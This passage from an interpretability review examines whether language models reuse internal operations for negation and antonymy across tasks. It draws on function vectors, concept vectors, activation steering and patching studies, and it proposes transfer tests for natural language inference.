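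The roles of individual heads were less stable. In Qwen3-14B, disabling 64 heads that Chen and colleagues had assigned to particular roles reduced accuracy from 94.8 to 53.0 per cent, close to guessing between "true" and "false", while disabling 64 others did not reduce it. In Llama 3.1 8B, disabling eight heads had much the same effect whichever role they had, and in Mistral 7B, disabling even random heads greatly reduced accuracy. Chen and colleagues analysed only problems that the models got right. They also say that they don't know what the MLPs compute, so a Boolean operation carried out in an MLP would be missing from their account.

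### From completing sentences to judging pairs

*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) has the closest link to NLI. Nguyen and colleagues studied models that write out a proof step by step, and looked for the attention heads that select the next premise and the next rule. For each choice, about 3 per cent of the heads were enough to restore nearly all of the model's normal preference. They found the heads using problems made of letters, then disabled them on ProofWriter and ProntoQA, two datasets in which a model judges whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. Accuracy in Microsoft's phi-4 fell to 41 and 35 per cent, close to chance, whereas disabling random heads had little effect.

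So components found on artificial problems can matter when a model judges whether something follows. But these models wrote out their reasoning, while those in the six-operation study answered with a single label. Some of the disabled heads also read facts and rules from the prompt, and in one example the model could no longer use any of the information in the problem. Such damage would hurt performance on many tasks, and scores on a general knowledge test also fell, though by less.

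The gap is wider for negation. To complete "Something that is not a gas is a", a model needs a word for something other than a gas, so constructing "solid" is useful. To judge "The company did not hire new engineers", it only needs to recognise that the hypothesis negates something the premise states. It doesn't need to represent what the company did instead, so the construction that Zhou and colleagues found may not occur.

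In most NLI data, a model can often get the right label just by detecting "not", whereas in sentence completion it gets the wrong answer if it ignores the word. A circuit traced on ordinary NLI pairs could therefore turn out to be only a detector for "not". This is less likely for a circuit that turns "not in Asia" into "America".

One could test this directly by finding the attention heads that matter for negation in sentence completion, then disabling them while the same model labels sentence pairs. If the heads serve both tasks, the model should mislabel pairs with negated hypotheses but not pairs with antonyms, as Davies's account of a common factor requires. It should also mislabel pairs in which both sentences contain "not" and the right label is "entailment". A detector that links "not" with contradiction would not help the model label those pairs correctly.

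## Whether an operation carries over to new formats and tasks

Disabling the same attention heads in two tasks tests whether a model reuses them. A more direct test is to take an internal state from one prompt, insert it into a prompt with different words, a different format or a different task, and see whether the model carries out the operation there. If a state taken from pairs such as hot–cold makes a model answer "small" to "big", the model must have combined the state with the new word, because the state can't have contained the answer. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, which may only be detecting the word "not", or a successful steering vector, which may only be making the model favour "contradiction".

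This dependence on the new input matters more than transfer itself, because a mere change of words can transfer too. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, describe the activation for a sentence as a sum of words tied to their grammatical roles:

h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here f is the vector for a word, r is the vector for its role (such as subject), and ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. W and b are the same for all sentences. If "the actor will see the chef" becomes "the linguist will see the chef", subtracting the first sentence's activation from the second's cancels the other terms and leaves W((f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject), whatever the verb and object are. In ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, differences between matching sentence pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.89.

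So a stable difference between activations may reflect only a changed word, even if it can steer the model on new sentences. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) reports symbolic structure in seven large language models. The researchers could edit the activation for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. A model with this structure could store "hired" as the premise's verb and "fired" as the hypothesis's verb until it chooses a label, without forming a separate state for antonymy.

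Antonymy can't be a fixed shift between word vectors. If adding a vector v to "hot" gave "cold", and adding it to "cold" gave "hot", then 2v would be 0. Whatever state makes a model produce antonyms must make the later layers act differently on each word.

### Vectors that trigger a task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found states that do this. They built them in three steps:

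1. They ran a model on prompts whose example pairs all showed one task, such as giving antonyms, and recorded each attention head's average output at the last token.
2. They ran it on prompts with shuffled answers, which hide the task. They replaced one head's output with its average from the good prompts and measured how much more probable the right answer became.
3. They picked the heads with the largest effect across all tasks (ten heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters) and added up those heads' average outputs for the task in question.

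Todd and colleagues added this sum, which they call the function vector, to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, on prompts without examples. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent in Llama 2 70B, counting only words that the model got right when given ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J gave an antonym 67.7 per cent of the time with the vector and 0.3 per cent without it.

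The vector can't work just by pushing the model towards one fixed answer, because different words have different antonyms. Todd and colleagues describe it as triggering a procedure instead of performing it, and it loses most of its effect when they add it in late layers, where little computation remains.

Function vectors are only indirect evidence about NLI, because they make a model produce an antonym, whereas NLI requires it to recognise one. And since the task in an NLI prompt is to choose a label, a function vector taken from such prompts would represent "label this pair" rather than negation or antonymy.

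The closest experiment on negation in sentences gives a mixed result. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) took sentences from online reviews and looked for vectors for two tasks, finding the negation word and finding the part of the sentence that it negates. They tested the vectors on sentences that the models handled correctly with ten examples. For the negation word, vectors restored up to about 90 per cent of correct answers in GPT-J and 80 per cent in Qwen3-4B. For the negated part, they restored between 0 and 50 per cent. Finding the negated part often requires several words of output, which may explain some of the gap. But the vectors worked better on the task that needs less understanding, and even with ten examples, neither model found the negation word more often than a simple baseline did (62.0 and 64.3 per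 cent against 64.7).

### Different prompts for the same relation

How far a vector transfers depends on what counts as a new format. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) took vectors from one wording of a task and added them to seven others, for twelve tasks and six models. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy with antonym vectors fell by less than 10 percentage points on a new wording. However, every wording named the task, as in "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =", so the vector only had to help the model perform a task the prompt already specified.

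Vectors meant to make the model name a broader category worked 90.2 per cent of the time in the base version of Gemma 2 9B but only 8.5 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, even when tested on the prompt wording they came from. Across tasks, the vectors tended to work where the model could already do the task without them, so Llama's low rate may reflect how it responds to these prompts more than whether it represents category membership.

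In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) changed the format more drastically. They used seven relations, including antonym, synonym, cause and effect, and category membership, each in three formats: English word pairs, word pairs in French or Spanish, and English multiple-choice questions. They ran 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in total, through two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

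They then ranked the attention heads in two ways. The first ranking, also used to find function vectors, measured how much a head's output restored the right answer on a prompt with a scrambled task. The second measured whether a head's outputs were more alike for two prompts with the same relation than for two with different relations, regardless of format. They summed the outputs of the top heads in the second ranking and called the result a concept vector.

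The heads with the strongest effect on the answer were not the ones that best encoded the relation across formats. The two rankings shared no heads in the top five in any model, and between zero and four in the top twenty. Some heads did rank high on both, however. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, the two top hundreds shared 28, while two random sets of 100 would share about ten.

Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from word pairs and the other from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even when the relations differed. A multiple-choice antonym vector was therefore closer to a multiple-choice synonym vector than to an antonym vector from word pairs.

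### What to answer to "salty"

The difference is easiest to see in a prompt with two possible readings. Opiełka and colleagues mixed examples of English antonyms with examples of English-to-French translation, and ended the prompt with "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave 49 per cent probability to the beginning of "salé", the French translation, and 2 per cent to "sweet". They then added antonym vectors from each format. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points.

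| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French word pairs | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet", so the function vector from French prompts encoded "antonym, in a foreign language". The one from multiple-choice prompts mostly encoded starting an answer with a bracket. The concept vector led to "sweet" each time. In a Spanish version of the test, concept vectors from English prompts raised the probability of Spanish antonyms, so they don't simply promote English words.

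"Salty" is a favourable example because Opiełka and colleagues chose the steering strength and the number of heads using antonym prompts. Across all relations, concept vectors had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched, but more consistent effects when the formats differed. Concept vectors also had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They seem able to strengthen a relation that the prompt already contains, but not to introduce one.

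### If the abstract state does not drive the answer

In this result, the concept heads carry information about antonymy that holds across formats, while the function-vector heads affect what the model does. A single reusable computation for antonymy would need one state that does both. A researcher who decodes antonymy across formats and then steers the same model with an antonym vector may therefore have found two different representations.

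Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations. The concept heads might detect the relation and pass it to the function-vector heads, which act on it, or they might belong to a separate backup route that has little effect in normal use. When they copied head outputs from one format into another, they again found function-vector heads and no concept heads, which counts somewhat against the first explanation. But this method tests one head at a time, so it could miss heads that matter only as a group. Disabling all the concept heads together would be a better test. Their ranking also favours heads that encode all seven relations, so it could miss a head that encodes only antonyms.

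Other studies also find several representations of one task in a single model. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compared function vectors from example pairs with function vectors from written instructions for the same tasks. Of the twenty most influential attention heads for each, only four were the same in the Llama 3.1 8B models and seven in two smaller models. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes another set of heads that represent the task, which are also mostly different from the function-vector heads.

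In NLI, a probe could accurately detect antonymy from an internal state that has little influence on the model's predicted label. The model might label "fired" and "hired" as a contradiction through a mechanism specific to the NLI prompt format, then fail when the same pair appears in a multiple-choice question, even though the probe works on both formats.

### Antonym and synonym in three languages

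In an experiment at Anthropic, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) changed the operation itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes how they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Their method breaks the model's activity into features, much like those of a sparse autoencoder, and traces how the features influence one another. In all three languages, they found one group of features for the operation (antonym), one for the word it applies to (small) and one for the language of the answer.

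The researchers then suppressed the antonym features and inserted synonym features from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the right language each time. When they instead replaced the "small" features with "hot" features from an English prompt, it gave an antonym of "hot" in each language. They could also change the language while keeping the operation and the word it applied to. If the model had stored the answer as a whole, these three parts would not be separately changeable.

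The operation swap is less conclusive than the word swap. It used only the word "small", and suppressing the antonym features also weakened the features that make the model output "large". With those features weakened, the model might output a word close in meaning to "small" without carrying out a synonym operation. Repeating the swap on "hot" and other words would test this. Lindsey and colleagues also inserted the synonym features at six times their normal strength, and the answer changed only once the strength reached about four times normal. The largest gap is that the experiment identifies the inputs to the operation, "antonym" and "small", but not the mechanism that turns them into "large". That mechanism seems to work by changing where attention heads attend, which their method can't trace.

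Later work supports this. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and found that the models used very similar features across languages, but that processing was language-specific when they produced output (*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*).

### Adding and removing "not" in translation

The best evidence of transfer for negation comes from translation. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) took 150 pairs of sentences that differ only in negation and calculated the average difference in activations for each of four languages. While a model translated a new sentence, they added this vector to the activations at the sentence's words or subtracted it from them. A trial counted as a success only if the translation gained or lost its negation and otherwise kept its content.

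Across six models, vectors from one language added and removed negation in the others, with average success rates of 80 to 95 per cent for each, whereas random vectors typically had no success. In the three models tested further, the English vector also worked in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, and usually on longer, more natural sentences.

One of the six models was Gemma 3 4B, where Aljaafari and colleagues could hardly change any labels by steering. In English, Nguyen and colleagues added negation in 98 per cent of cases and removed it in 88 per cent. They multiplied the average difference by two, four or six and applied it to every word of the sentence. The tasks differ, but a single direction can clearly control negation in this model, which makes it more likely that Aljaafari and colleagues' steering was too weak or applied in the wrong place.

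Translation has no NLI labels, so a label can't explain these results, but a surface cue could. All the sentences contain an explicit marker such as "not", "ne … pas" or the Chinese "不", and the vector might represent a negation word in a form the languages share. In Gemma, a single sparse autoencoder feature that responds mainly to such markers controlled negation about as well as the full vector did. Some evidence suggests that the vector represents more than the marker. In 44 cases the models had translated a negated Chinese sentence with a word such as "unwilling", and subtracting the vector reversed the meaning in 68 per cent of them. But the Chinese originals still contained a marker, so the subtraction may have removed the model's representation of that marker before the model produced "unwilling".

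### An operation as a change of state

Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Latent Assembly*, set a stricter standard. For them, an operation is a rule that turns one internal state into another, and it counts as the same operation wherever it occurs in the network. If z is the state before the operation and O is the rule, then

R(T(W(z))) ≈ O(z)

W writes the state z into the activations at one layer, T is the model's own computation from that layer to a later one, and R reads the resulting state. The rule must hold for states that researchers write in, on prompts they did not use to find the rule. If the operation negates the whole hypothesis, O would swap "entailment" and "contradiction" and leave "neutral" unchanged. Adding the same vector to every state cannot do this.

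Chen and colleagues first tested their method on transformers they had built from written programs, so they knew how the networks worked. The networks rearranged sequences, such as by reversing them or shifting them by two places. Some performed the same rearrangement but calculated the sequence length differently. The researchers took twelve examples of six rearrangements and hid which rearrangement each example showed. For each of the 66 possible pairs, they tested whether one rule predicted both examples as well as two separate rules did.

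All 66 decisions about whether a pair shared an operation were correct. Always answering "different" would get at least 54 right, because most pairs are different, so the margins are stronger evidence than the score. Sharing a rule across a pair added no error when the operation was the same and at least 0.27 when it was different. Comparing the attention heads that the examples used gave the right answer for only 33 pairs, so where a computation happened was a poor guide to which operation it performed.

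They also checked whether operations combine correctly, using rotations and reflections of a square. A quarter turn followed by a reflection gives a different result from the reflection followed by the turn. They found the rules from networks that performed a single operation, then chained those rules to predict ten combinations from eight starting positions. All 80 predictions were correct, and chaining the rules in reverse gave wrong predictions whenever the order mattered.

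### Alice's city in another table

Chen and colleagues studied how pretrained models look things up in a table. They divided this into SELECT, which picks a record, and LOAD, which retrieves one of its fields. To find out what passes from SELECT to LOAD, they gave the model a table and asked for the job in the first record, which was Alice's. They then copied the internal state after SELECT into a run with a different table and a question about Bob's city. The model's answer in that second run helps distinguish between several accounts of what the copied state represents.

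| Answer | What the copied state would have to hold |
|---|---|
| doctor (Alice's job in the original table) | the answer itself |
| lawyer (Alice's job in the new table) | the record and the field |
| Lima (Alice's city in the new table) | only the choice of record |

Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma 4 12B returned the equivalent of "Lima" every time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 83 per cent of the time. The models had combined a record chosen in one run with a field and a value from another. The state also held more than the name. When two records had the same name, a reference taken from other questions still picked the right one 91 per cent of the time in Qwen and 96 per cent in Gemma, whereas the name alone would pick it about half the time.

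They then joined operations from separate tasks. They found LOAD in table look-up, ADD in arithmetic and COMPARE in questions about quantities. For each operation, they fitted a translator for its output or input using only that operation's own task. Finally, they chained all three on a new problem that required looking up a sensor's reading, adding a correction, and comparing the sum with a threshold. The table gives accuracy on 150 problems.

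| Method | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Three linked operations | 81% | 81% |
| COMPARE alone, given the right internal state | 90% | 80% |
| Model answering directly | 33% | 32% |
| Model writing out its reasoning | 100% | 100% |

The chain's 81 per cent is usually compared with the 90 per cent for Qwen, which measures how well the model's own COMPARE works when the researchers give it the correct state, not how well the model solves the problem unaided. The chain was much better than a direct answer but worse than written reasoning. With the chain, Qwen got every unequal comparison right but only 42 per cent of the ties, while Gemma did better on ties.

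When Chen and colleagues redirected LOAD to another sensor, Qwen's answer changed to match that sensor in 99 per cent of cases. The later operations were therefore using the particular value passed along the chain. But this does not show that the models link the operations this way themselves. Copying one operation's raw state into the next failed every time, so the links depended on the translators. The researchers' software also started each operation separately.

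### States a model can use and states it does use

An inserted state may have the intended effect even though the model normally gets the same information elsewhere. To show the difference, Chen and colleagues built two kinds of transformer that behave identically. The later layers read a certain state in the first kind and a duplicate of it in the second. Changing the original state changed the answer as predicted in all 64 trials with the first kind and in none of the 64 with the second.

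Nobody knows how Qwen and Gemma actually reach their answers. To test whether they use the small subspace found for an operation, researchers took two prompts with different answers and exchanged only that subspace between them. The answer switched in 89 to 99 per cent of cases, compared with at most 0.6 per cent when they exchanged everything except the subspace. The researchers conclude that the models' own computation uses this subspace.

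These two figures are less independent than they seem. In a linear network, the effects of exchanging the diagonal part of the state and exchanging everything else must add up to the effect of exchanging the whole state, so if one has the full effect, the other has none. The tiny network that illustrated dormant pathways shows the same pattern as Qwen and Gemma, even though it normally makes no use of that diagonal. Its output is the third unit plus twice the second. Exchanging only the diagonal part turned (3, 0, 3) into (5, 2, 3) and switched the output from 3 to 7. Exchanging everything else gives (5, −2, 7), so the output stays at 7 − 4 = 3.

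Language models aren't linear, and the pattern shows that changing the rest of the state can't switch the answer while the subspace keeps its old value. The evidence that the model normally uses this subspace would be stronger if deleting the subspace also stopped the model from answering, and if the result didn't depend on any part of the subspace that later layers don't use.

### A transfer test for sentence pairs

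The record swap has a close equivalent for broader and narrower nouns. An experimenter could run a model on the premise "The company hired new engineers" and the hypothesis "The company hired new staff", then copy the state that supposedly holds the noun relation into a prompt that mixes examples of broader and narrower words and ends with "painting". If the state holds the relation, the model should answer with a broader word such as "artwork", which occurs in neither prompt. If it holds the nouns, the likely error is "staff". If it holds the label, it should not favor "artwork" over "portrait".

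Adding "not" to both original sentences makes the test stricter because the label changes from entailment to neutral, but "staff" is still broader than "engineers", so the answer should still be "artwork". For antonymy, a state taken from a pair with "hired" and "fired" should lead the model to turn "buy" into "sell".

For negation, the experimenter could derive the vector from translation, which involves no NLI labels, and add it to both sentences while the model judges a pair. This should reverse the direction of entailment between the nouns, changing the answer for "staff" from entailment to neutral and the answer for "software engineers" from neutral to entailment. A push towards "contradiction" would produce neither change. The same vector should also work on other wordings of negation. Yoon and colleagues used "not", "never" and "by no means" in their questions. "Failed to hire" would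 be a harder case, and Nguyen and colleagues leave such verbs to future work. Subtracting the vector from "The company failed to hire new engineers" should make the model treat the engineers as hired.

Success on these tests would be difficult to explain by labels, vocabulary or surface cues. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a model may represent the same relation differently for judging a sentence and for completing a word list. The experimenter might then need a translator between the two forms, as in *Latent Assembly*, and would have to show that a successful result comes from the model's representations and not from the translator itself. It would help to fit the translator on some nouns and test it on others, and to repeat the procedure on a network with random weights.

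Sentence pairs are also less structured than the material in these studies. A table has fixed fields, and a question about it specifies which record to select and which value to load, so the researchers could guess where one step ends and the next begins. An NLI hypothesis can differ from its premise in several words, and nobody knows at which word or layer a model would finish identifying the operation, or whether it identifies one before it predicts the label.
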